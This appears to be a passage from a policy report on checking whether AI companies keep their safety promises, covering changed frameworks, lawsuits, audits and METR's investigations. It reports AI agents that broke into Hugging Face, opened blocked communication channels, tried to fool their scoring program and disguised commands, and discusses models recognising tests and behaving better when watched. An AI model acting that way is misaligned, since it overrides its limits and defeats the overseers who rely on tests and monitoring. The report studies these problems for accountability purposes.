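Gallagher points to Grok 4.1 Thinking's 49% as just inside the limit, though she mistakenly calls it an honesty rate. A single score this close to the limit proves nothing, even if it looks suspicious, because a company that tested fairly could get the same result. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 52%. A model whose true rate was 51% would score below 50% on about a quarter of fresh sets of 1,000 questions. If the company could run five such sets and report the best score, its chance of passing would be about 77%. Nothing in the card suggests that xAI did this.

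Several scores just below the limit would be better evidence than one. If nobody is aiming at the limit, scores within a point or two of it should fall above it about as often as below, so a single score just below it is unsurprising. Nine or more of ten such scores would fall below it by chance only about 1% of the time. Among xAI's comparable scores, only Grok 4.1 Thinking's is that close to the limit. The company also published scores of 63% and 71.9%, which it probably wouldn't have done if its main concern had been to appear compliant.

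Even a clear pattern of scores just below 50% could have an innocent explanation, because a limit is supposed to make a company keep training a model until it passes. A tester would have to write new questions of the same kind to find out whether the training improved honesty in general or only the answers to these 1,000 public questions. A rate of 49% on the old questions and 60% on the new ones would be much stronger evidence of gaming than any number of scores just below 50%.

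The November card's comparison with an older model, Grok 4, is more informative. Grok 4's rate was 43% and Grok 4.1's was 49%, a larger increase than chance would usually produce. In the card, xAI credits honesty training with reducing how often Grok 4.1 lies. That may be true relative to the same model without the training, but the released model still lied more than its predecessor while staying within the limit.

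The later scores can't show how much xAI's models improved, because the test changed. In April 2026, xAI reported 27% for Grok 4.20 on a modified version of MASK. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) no longer counts an answer as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. That correction is sensible, because playing a role isn't lying. But the drop from 27% to 1.9% combines the effect of the new grading with any real change in the models. Grading one old model both ways would have separated the two effects.

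### Changing the promise

xAI (2025) kept the MASK limit when it revised its framework at the end of December 2025. The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 no longer contains it. In its place, xAI (2026) promises to release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, after reviewing "risk tiers" and all the available evidence. The new framework doesn't mention the old limit, so a reader learns that it has gone only by comparing the versions. Since the recent scores were far below 50%, xAI did not need to drop the limit to release those models. The practical effect is that a future model could score 60% without breaking any published number.

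Anthropic's changes drew more attention because the company had promised more. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had committed it to pausing if a model reached a dangerous level of ability before the matching safeguards were ready. Gallagher describes two steps by which this promise stopped binding the company.

Shortly before a California law began requiring large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher says this framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The legal duty applied to this framework, while the more detailed promises stayed in Anthropic's voluntary policy. An auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed the compliance framework would probably find that it had, but would learn little about whether it had kept the promises the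 public knew about.

A company can have an innocent reason for keeping two documents, because its lawyers will be wary of making an ambitious research policy legally enforceable, particularly if the policy's tests are still experimental. If the law punishes the breach of a detailed promise more readily than the breach of a vague one, every company has a reason to be vague. Anthropic's choice is therefore understandable, but an outsider who uses legal compliance as an indicator still has to check which document the law covers.

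In February 2026, Anthropic released the third version of its policy, which dropped the commitment to pause. The company gave competition as a reason. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while rivals were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said instead that the policy had created pressure to play down a model's abilities, because admitting to dangerous ones could have forced a ruinous slowdown.

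Karnofsky may be right that a company's reports will become more honest if a bad test result no longer stops a release, because staff will have less reason to choose an easy test or interpret a borderline result generously. The new version also promised regular public reports on risk. But the old rule was valuable because a bad result had consequences, and Anthropic may have made its measurements more reliable by weakening those consequences.

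The strongest reason to think this wasn't gaming is that Anthropic made the change openly, with a version number and an explanation. Unlike software that hides a car's emissions, the revision concealed nothing, and anyone can read both versions and decide whether to trust the company less. A company also has to be able to correct a promise it discovers was a mistake, and Anthropic had never presented its policy as permanent.

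The opposing argument is that a commitment to pause matters only when pausing is expensive, so a company that drops it at that point has not given up much. According to Gallagher, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argued that the investors and computing companies behind expensive training runs would not tolerate commitments that cut into their returns. Anthropic could also have foreseen competition when it made its promise, which makes competition a weaker reason for changing course, though the company could reply that it had expected rivals or governments to follow its example.

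An open revision is better described as withdrawing a promise than as faking compliance with one, but it still makes any indicator that measures only whether a company follows its current rules unreliable. A company could get a perfect score every year by relaxing any rule it was about to break. Evaluators can avoid this by also grading companies against their original promises and recording how long before a relevant release each change came. A revision made a year before any model approaches the threshold is much less suspicious than one made the week before.

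Withdrawing a promise also differs from claiming to have kept it by other means and insisting that nothing has changed, as the Indian distributor did with its larger bottle of Vaseline. Anthropic did not claim that its new policy still committed it to pause.

### Models that recognise tests

A model can behave better in tests than in real use even if nobody at the company wants it to. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for behaving well in artificial situations, and a model may learn to recognise these situations and respond to them differently from real ones. xAI warned in its 2025 framework that a system which recognises a testing environment may change its behaviour, intentionally or unintentionally. The test results would then be misleading in the same way as Volkswagen's, even though no engineer had written software to cheat.

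Suppose a model recognises a share r of tests and behaves perfectly whenever it does. If it fails on a share f of real requests, the tester will measure

measured failure rate = (1 − r) × f

A model that fails on 2% of real requests, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well on those, will appear to fail on only 0.2%. Normally, 300 tests without a failure support an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate. If the model recognised 90% of them, only about 30 would be evidence of how it handles real requests, and the limit would rise to about 10%.

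Nobody inside or outside the companies knows r very well. The usual way to estimate it is to count how often the model's written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. xAI found this in 9% of its automated audits of Grok 4.20. If r were 9%, a limit of 1% would become only 1.1%. But xAI cautions that the figure doesn't rule out awareness that the model never expressed, so 9% is closer to a minimum.

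The problem appears to be growing. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI reported in December 2026 that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. This is fairly strong evidence because OpenAI has an interest in not admitting something that casts doubt on its own safety results. Partly for this reason, the company relies on more than fixed tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also lists monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to bring out bad behaviour.

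The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests models before their release, published related findings the day before. Its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening. The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the team had anticipated. Overseers often depend on a model's written reasoning to see what it is planning. If that reasoning becomes less informative, testers will also find it harder to notice when a model has recognised that it is being tested.

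A model that recognises a test may still behave as it otherwise would. Testers can check by giving it the same task in a more realistic and a less realistic form. If it misbehaves more often in the more realistic form, the less realistic one understated how often it misbehaves. The difference is only a lower bound on that understatement, because the model may have recognised some of the more realistic versions as tests too.

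### Defences and their costs

Unannounced inspections are the obvious defence against a company that behaves well only when it expects to be checked. Suppose a company gains 1 unit for each day it breaks a rule, loses P units if an inspector catches it, and is inspected one day in every six. If it knows the day, it obeys the rule on that day and breaks it on the other five, however large P is. If the day is random, the expected penalty for each day of misconduct is P/6, so the company obeys every day if P is more than 6 and breaks the rule every day if P is less than 6.

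Random inspections can be worse than announced ones when penalties are weak, because an announced inspection at least gets people to behave well on the day. The economist Edward Lazear made this argument in 2006 about speeding drivers and school exams. It applies well to voluntary commitments, where the penalty is often only bad publicity. Surprise tests of AI models are still worth running because they measure ordinary behaviour, but outsiders shouldn't expect the tests alone to change that behaviour.

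Black-box testers can choose when to test, but hiding who they are is harder. A company may recognise a research group's account, payment card or habit of sending hundreds of similar questions. Testers can use ordinary accounts and mix their questions with everyday requests, but this is slow and expensive. A tester who hides each of 300 test questions among 19 harmless ones has to send 6,000 requests. The company's terms may forbid the tests, and it may close the accounts. Disguised testers also lose access to the special model versions that companies give to approved evaluators, and they need those versions to measure dangerous abilities.

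Hiding the tester's identity doesn't stop the model from recognising an artificial task. AIAIAI.FYI advises software developers to use realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal the test. The most realistic material is real conversations, but these contain private information and mostly belong to the companies. Realism can also be dangerous. If a model can't tell a test from a real computer network, very reliable barriers must separate the two, and several companies' barriers failed in 2026.

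Using several indicators at once makes gaming harder, especially when they rely on different methods, as the road tests and satellites did. It also produces more false alarms. Suppose an honest company has a 95% chance of passing each of five independent tests, and a company that games some of them has a 50% chance of passing each. The table shows how often each company would fail.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Honest company | Gaming company | Likelihood ratio |
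|---|---|---|---|
| At least one failure in five | 23% | 97% | 4 |
| At least two failures in five | 2% | 81% | 36 |

Waiting for a company to fail a second test before accusing it misses more companies that game the indicator, but makes the accusation far more reliable. This gain depends on the tests being independent. Five benchmarks built from similar public questions may all reward the same training, in which case a company that games one will also have gamed the others.

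The easiest defence against changed promises is to save a dated copy of every safety framework and system card somewhere the company doesn't control. Without the older versions, nobody could show that xAI had dropped its MASK limit. The main drawback is that companies that expect critics to compare every version may write promises too general to ever need changing. Archivists also have to read the changes closely, since most revisions are harmless and some make the rules stricter.

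*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) studies mathematically when an audit can resist manipulation. The company may change its model after the audit, but the new model must still give the same answers to the auditor's questions. The paper calls an estimate manipulation-proof if it stays accurate for every such model.

The number of questions an auditor needs depends on how flexible the model is. Suppose a lender must approve or reject people by a single income cut-off. An auditor with a list of 1,000 possible incomes can find the cut-off in about ten questions by asking about the middle of the remaining range each time. The lender then can't change its treatment of anyone on the list without contradicting an answer it has already given. But if the model is flexible enough to memorise those ten answers and treat every other income differently, the answers hardly constrain the lender.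 *Under Manipulations, Are Some AI Models Harder to Audit?* (Godinot et al., 2024) proves that for models flexible enough to fit any data, no way of choosing questions does better than random sampling.

Large language models are so flexible that an outsider probably can't rely on a few well-chosen questions. A large random sample that the company can't predict is safer. Testers can still follow the lesson from India that a test should be public if they publish their rules, scoring method and pass mark in advance and keep only the questions secret. They can also publish a digital fingerprint of the questions in advance, so that anyone can later confirm they didn't swap in harder ones after seeing the answers.

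A tester has to send secret questions to the company's servers to get answers, so the company can find the questions in its records and train its next model on them. A question is fully reliable only the first time someone uses it, so testers who want to check every new model have to keep paying for new questions.

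## What has followed when outsiders found an apparent breach?

Outsiders have found several apparent breaches of AI safety promises, and the companies have usually responded with a denial, an explanation or a new version of the rule. Governments have acted mainly when a company's product appeared to harm someone, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. By early December 2026, government investigations and lawsuits had apparently produced no public finding that an AI company violated the law by breaking a safety promise.

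### An accord with no enforcer

In February 2024, 27 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, signed an accord on deceptive AI content in elections. Its eight commitments included developing marks of origin, detecting and responding to deceptive content, and being open with the public about their policies. A year later the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, published a review of the companies' progress.

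The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) drew on three occasions when the 27 companies that signed the accord could report what they had done. When Senator Mark Warner wrote to them, 85% gave him some information. Fewer than half sent an update for the accord's website, and only 12 answered the Brennan Center. On average, the reports covered about two thirds of the commitments.

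The Brennan Center scored generously, taking each company's best answer from the three occasions and accepting its claims without checking them. Many answers still earned only partial credit because they contained so little information. The social media platform X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but did not explain how they worked. Google, by contrast, reported contributing €25 million to a fact-checking fund, which an outsider could at least try to confirm.

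The review could not go much further because the signatories had never agreed on measures of progress, and the accord gave independent groups no way to audit the companies. A company that ignored the Brennan Center's letter may have kept most of its commitments, but its silence is reasonable evidence that it broke its promise of openness. The review ended with recommendations, including a common fund to pay for audits, because nobody had the power to order anything.

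### When a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

A company that makes a promise voluntarily can still break the law by misleading people about it. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces it. Under the FTC's policy statement of 1983, a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

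1. The company makes a statement, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead consumers.
2. Consumers who are misled are interpreting the company reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. It also presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material.

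The company must also have a reasonable basis for any objective claim when it makes it. The evidence required depends partly on the harm a false claim could do and what experts in the field would consider adequate. Suppose an AI company advertises that it monitors all its experimental models around the clock. An outsider would have to find an unmonitored model to refute this, but the FTC can demand the evidence the company had when it made the claim, and can win if that evidence was inadequate. This removes much of the advantage a company gets from controlling the records.

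If consumers could reasonably read a statement in two ways and one of those readings is false, the FTC can hold the company responsible for the false one. OpenAI's argument that its framework was ambiguous about GPT-5.3-Codex would therefore not necessarily protect it under section 5. But the FTC would first have to show that the rule mattered to customers, and few people choose a coding assistant by reading the safeguards table in its developer's framework. A hospital or bank that did read the table would be a better example for the FTC's case.

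Other promises would be harder to enforce this way. "We take safety seriously" is too vague to be an objective claim, and a company that openly withdraws a promise before acting against it may not be deceiving anyone about its current rules.

### The Facebook orders

Enforcement can be slow, as it was with Facebook's privacy promises. In December 2009, the company made public some information that users might have set as private, such as their lists of friends. Privacy groups complained to the FTC that month, but the FTC didn't issue its own complaint until November 2011. That complaint also alleged that when users limited their information to friends, the apps those friends used could still collect it.

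Facebook settled without paying a fine. The final order, in August 2012, banned further misrepresentations about privacy and required an outside assessment of the company's privacy programme every two years for 20 years. The order was valuable mainly because the FTC can seek a civil penalty for each violation of an order, but usually can't fine a company for a first deception under section 5.

In March 2018, newspapers reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users through an app. The FTC investigated and concluded that Facebook had violated the 2012 order. In July 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue, and to accept a new order requiring a privacy committee on its board. A court approved the settlement in April 2020, more than ten years after the first complaint.

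The required assessments had not prevented this. The accounting firm PwC reported that Facebook's privacy controls worked effectively over the two years to February 2017, although Facebook had learned during that period that its users' data had been misused. An AI company could release dozens of models in the time this case took. The Facebook orders are still the best evidence that a broken public promise can lead to a large penalty, at least when a company is already under an order.

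### Laws that hold companies to their own rules

Newer laws remove the need to show that a promise influenced customers. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini that companies choose the rules, but "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it".

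The law also forbids false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation.

The maximum therefore depends on how a court counts violations. If OpenAI should have published a tier for three models in all four risk categories, as Forlini describes the commitment, a court might count three violations or twelve, for a maximum of $3 million or $12 million. Either sum is small for such a company. Gallagher reports that Anthropic was approaching $20 billion in annual revenue, which would be about $1 million every 26 minutes.

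New York's RAISE Act imposes a similar duty to publish and follow a safety framework. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, with effect from January 2027, so it could not be used against any breach alleged in 2026. The European Union's AI Act places its own duties on developers of general-purpose models and has much larger fines. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and restrict their sale.

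| Law | What it can enforce | Enforcer | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, section 5 | Public claims that would mislead consumers | FTC | Usually none for a first deception, about $53,000 per violation of an order (2025 figure) |
| SB 53 | The company's own published framework | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | The company's own published framework | New York's attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
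| EU AI Act | Legal duties on transparency and risk | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum EU penalty would be $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. But a developer is most exposed to the EU law once it puts a model on the market, and the worst incidents of 2026 happened in tests.

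### Investigations and lawsuits in 2026

The FTC's investigation comes closest to testing whether companies' safety claims match their conduct. On 30 September 2026, the agency confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). It had opened the investigation that summer. Capelouto and Gold (2026) report in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that it did so before OpenAI's model went out of control, so the breach at Hugging Face can't have been the original reason.

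On 14 October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests for evidence. An unnamed source cited by Curi (2026) in *Scoop* said that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. The request for marketing documents suggests that the FTC wants to compare what the companies told customers with what they did. The source also said that the agency planned to make senior executives testify. A spokesperson confirmed the demands but declined further comment, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

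The investigation also covers METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities. The FTC may only want METR's evidence. But if helping to check a company's promises exposes small organisations to such demands, fewer may volunteer.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went further and filed a lawsuit in San Francisco on 16 November. He had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach, and his office had served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September. According to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law.

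The lawsuit relies at least partly on older and broader laws than SB 53. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's public nuisance law and its unfair competition law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The complaint alleges that OpenAI gave the public misleading assurances that it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but that passage doesn't identify the policies, which could be the published framework, unpublished rules or both.

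According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Outsiders could hardly have learned this by themselves. A company has little reason to invent such an admission, although "lost control" may be the state's wording. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is true, even subpoenas had not produced a full list of incidents.

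*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson's reply that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". He added that OpenAI had worked constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so. Other companies did have similar incidents, which is relevant to whether OpenAI was unusually careless but doesn't answer the charge that it misled people about its oversight.

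The same office had first tried negotiating with OpenAI. In October 2025, when OpenAI changed its corporate structure, the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) announced concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized". Just over a year later, the complaint accused OpenAI of putting growth ahead of safety. A court could find that accusation much harder to judge than whether OpenAI had met a numerical requirement for monitoring its tests.

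California does not appear to have taken public action specifically on the Midas Project's allegations under SB 53. The office may be investigating them without announcing it, or the lawsuit may include them. The office may also have decided that a break-in to another company's systems makes a better first case than a missing risk tier, because a judge can understand a break-in without first deciding what "practicable" means in a safety framework.

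Several other lawsuits are under way:

- Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. The Florida Attorney General alleges that they falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. The state asked for a temporary injunction on 28 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026).
- A group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October under consumer protection laws. Curi reports that they accuse the company of misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.
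- Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November. Much of the opening of the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) consists of executives' own warnings and press reports of incidents.

The nonprofits' lawsuit will show how far outsiders can get without government backing. Under California's unfair competition law, private plaintiffs can't collect civil penalties and must show that they lost money or property. In 2023 the state's supreme court accepted that an organisation can meet that requirement by diverting staff time to deal with the practice it is challenging. The nonprofits may meet it too, but in the opening pages of their complaint they mostly argue that the technology is too dangerous to continue as it is, rather than that each company broke a particular promise.

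The European Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the incidents in October. It had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations and could open them that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the two companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Opening a formal investigation would not mean that the Commission had found a violation.

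The Commission may also lack authority over these incidents, because the AI Act exempts research and the models escaped during tests. Stanciuc reports that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment, but that legal experts have questioned this. If the sceptics are right, the EU will have less power over internal experiments, which outsiders can't see, than over released products, which they can already test.

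### Should companies write their own rules?

Gallagher argues that SB 53 and the RAISE Act enforce the wrong thing, because both give legal force to rules that the companies write. A company that could be punished for breaking a strong rule can write a weak one instead. She says the laws set few minimum standards for a framework, nobody independent verifies compliance, and nothing stops a company from weakening a rule that has become inconvenient. SB 53 requires companies to justify changes, which leaves a useful record but doesn't prevent the changes.

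According to Gallagher, Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump White House, considers the law's lack of detailed requirements arguably a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to know the best standards. He would rather have technologists take the lead. xAI's experience with the MASK benchmark supports him to some extent. The benchmark's original scoring counted obvious role-play as lying, so writing the 50% limit into law would have made a flawed measure compulsory for everyone.

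But Ball's argument is stronger against fixed technical standards than against minimum requirements. A law could require every company to name a test, a score and a consequence in advance, but let the company choose each one. It could also require three months' notice before a company weakens a rule. Companies could still correct a bad test, but they could no longer drop an inconvenient limit in the week of a release.

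Gallagher prefers a comparison with accounting. In the United States, a private board of experts, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the rules that auditors check companies against, so the companies do not write their own. A federal regulator supervises the board. Gallagher also cites a proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would decide what outcomes it wanted and license competing private bodies to develop ways to achieve them.

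Both ideas answer Ball's worry about slow and inexpert legislators, but each has its own problems. Accountants knew from long experience what sound accounts look like, whereas AI researchers have no comparable agreement about what a safe model looks like. Licensed bodies competing for AI companies' business would be tempted to offer easier rules, so the government would need enough expertise to notice. That is easier than writing every rule itself, but the government would still have to make some technical judgements.

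### Do penalties favour vague promises?

Critics of self-written rules assume that the law punishes precise promises more than vague ones. Some simple arithmetic shows when this would be true. Ignoring legal costs,

expected fine = chance that a court finds a breach × size of the fine

Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models. One had promised not to release a model that scores above 50% on a named test, and its model scored 63%. The other had promised to release a model only if the risks were "acceptable". If the chance that a court finds a breach is 90% for the first company and 10% for the second (both figures are invented), and the fine is $1 million, the expected fines are $900,000 and $100,000, so the company with the vague promise can expect to pay $800,000 less for the same conduct.

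Vagueness can also hurt an honest company, because a hostile official might persuade a court that its risks were not acceptable. Suppose that the chance of wrongly losing such a case is 5% with the vague rule and 1% with the precise one. The precise rule then saves an honest company $40,000. If q is the chance that a company will end up breaking its rule, the vague version is cheaper when

800,000 × q > 40,000 × (1 − q)

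which means when q is above about 4.8%. With these figures, a company that is almost certain to comply should prefer the precise rule, and one that sees a small but real chance of wanting an exception should prefer the vague one. Since nobody knows what next year's models will be able to do, most companies would probably be in the second position.

The evidence is mixed. Anthropic's two frameworks fit the prediction best, since the legal duty applied to the vaguer one. Both came from the same company and covered similar risks, so differences between companies can't explain the contrast. But Anthropic later weakened the voluntary policy too, which the legal duty did not cover.

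OpenAI's documents suggest the opposite, since only the framework it wrote for regulators has tiers for loss of control. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of omitting those tiers only because OpenAI had described them. If California fined OpenAI for that omission but took no action against rivals with less detailed frameworks, other companies' lawyers would have a good reason to advise against detail.

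The fines are probably too small to have much influence on how companies word their promises. If delaying a release by a month would cost a company $100 million, a fine would have to exceed $111 million to deter a breach that a court is 90% likely to find, and $1 billion if the chance is 10%. A $1 million fine would not deter the breach in either case. Legal costs, bad publicity and the risk of further lawsuits likely matter more, and a clear breach makes all of these worse.

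Raising the fine alone would widen the gap. At $100 million per violation, the vague promise in the example would save its company $80 million instead of $800,000. Larger penalties therefore make sense only alongside minimum requirements for precision, so that a company can't avoid the penalties by promising less.

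## When is access inside the company still needed?

A precise promise with a large penalty has little effect if nobody can tell whether the company broke it. Outsiders need access to a company's records, staff or unreleased models when a breach would leave no trace outside the company, or when they have found a trace but can't tell what caused it. Anthropic and OpenAI each provided an example in the summer of 2026.

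In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three break-ins by Claude models. The company had searched about 141,000 test transcripts before then, but SecurityWeek reports that it missed a separate batch. Anthropic came across that batch in August while compiling material for METR, which was investigating the incidents, and found that it contained a fourth break-in, from January. A company may therefore search its own records more thoroughly when it expects an inspection, though Anthropic might have found the batch anyway.

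OpenAI's case shows that outside evidence of an incident can reveal little about its cause. Hugging Face could see an intrusion on its own servers, but the explanation was in OpenAI's records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 of OpenAI's agents (models working through a task on their own) took part in the attack. People had previously believed the number was one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

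The agents were doing hacking exercises, some of which had mistakenly been made impossible to solve. They found a way to exchange messages, which was supposed to be blocked, and looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. A faulty exercise, weak barriers between agents and training that rewards cheating could all contribute to such a break-in, and each would relate to a different promise.

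### AVERI's proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) argues that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a safety test, or whether a company softened or withheld bad results. It accepts that companies should keep some of these details confidential. It therefore proposes that independent experts get secure access to non-public information, so they can verify a company's safety claims and judge its practices against relevant standards.

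The lead author, Miles Brundage, used to work on policy at OpenAI. He founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes such audits, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR, so their employers could gain work from it. But the proposal makes modest claims for the audits that are possible today. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

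| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Possible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks, using the model through an API, the connection that software developers use | Much of what the company says | Yes, the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | Months, with partial access to the model's inner workings, plus logs and staff interviews | Less of what the company says | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading companies |
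| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Deeper access than AAL-2 | Progressively less, until at AAL-4 the auditor can rule out significant deception | No |

Even an AAL-2 audit could therefore miss a breach if a company set out to deceive the auditor, but it would still allow some of the stronger tests that Casper and colleagues found impossible with black-box access.

The auditors would examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions, where a broken commitment leaves the fewest traces outside. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict nondisclosure agreement. The board would receive the full report, and the public would receive a summary or redacted version.

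Audits can also go out of date quickly. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, so that the finding lapses if, for example, the company changes the model. That would keep people from relying on outdated findings, but it wouldn't give auditors better methods.

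### What companies let METR see

METR reviewed several companies' work in 2026, with different access each time:

- In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.
- In May, METR (2026) judged that another Anthropic report, on the risks of AI that automates research, did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what the reviewers had seen, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.
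- Also in May, METR published a report on risks from AI agents inside companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had let it test internal models and read their written reasoning. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control.

The critical review in May is good evidence that a reviewer who depends on a company's cooperation can still reach an unwelcome conclusion. The review also seems to have had an effect, since METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

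The Hugging Face investigation was more restricted. The Decoder lists what METR considers necessary for a thorough investigation of this kind, and OpenAI provided only part of it.

| What METR says it needs | What it got at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | Access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up about 5% of the agents, but not to the unreleased model that made up about 95% |
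| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training |

OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use the unreleased model either, because the company had shut it down after the incident.

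METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI set the period METR could examine, from 26 June to 13 July. That excluded similar message boards from May and the agents' intrusions into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. METR's remit also didn't include judging whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned remedies were adequate. The investigation therefore provides a lot of information about what the agents did, but little direct evidence of whether OpenAI had kept its safety promises.

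OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR says the cuts removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. It took no fee, but it used about $400,000 of free API credits for the analysis. It also acknowledges that the investigators knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. The investigators stand by their substantive conclusions.

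OpenAI widened METR's access when the investigators pointed out gaps. It had planned a single two-day visit and at first supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected. It then invited the team back twice, for six days in all, and added 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search. To check how complete the records were, METR drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts they came from.

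Even complete records can be false. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had disguised some commands as others, though only in small experiments that were easy to spot. The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but couldn't rule them out.

### The auditors promised in the White House accord

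Stan reports that by early December 2026, the main progress on the accord's promise of outside audits was the 31 December deadline for hiring the auditors, which came out of a meeting between the six companies and the government's AI task force.

The accord's four steps do not specify how much the auditor must be able to see. A few weeks of testing through an API, the lowest of AVERI's levels, might satisfy them. The public would therefore learn less from the auditors' names than from the terms of their contracts, such as who chooses the questions, which records the auditor can demand, and whether the company can edit the report.

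Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises what the headline calls a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells AI assessments, so she has a commercial interest in the answer. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit body, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

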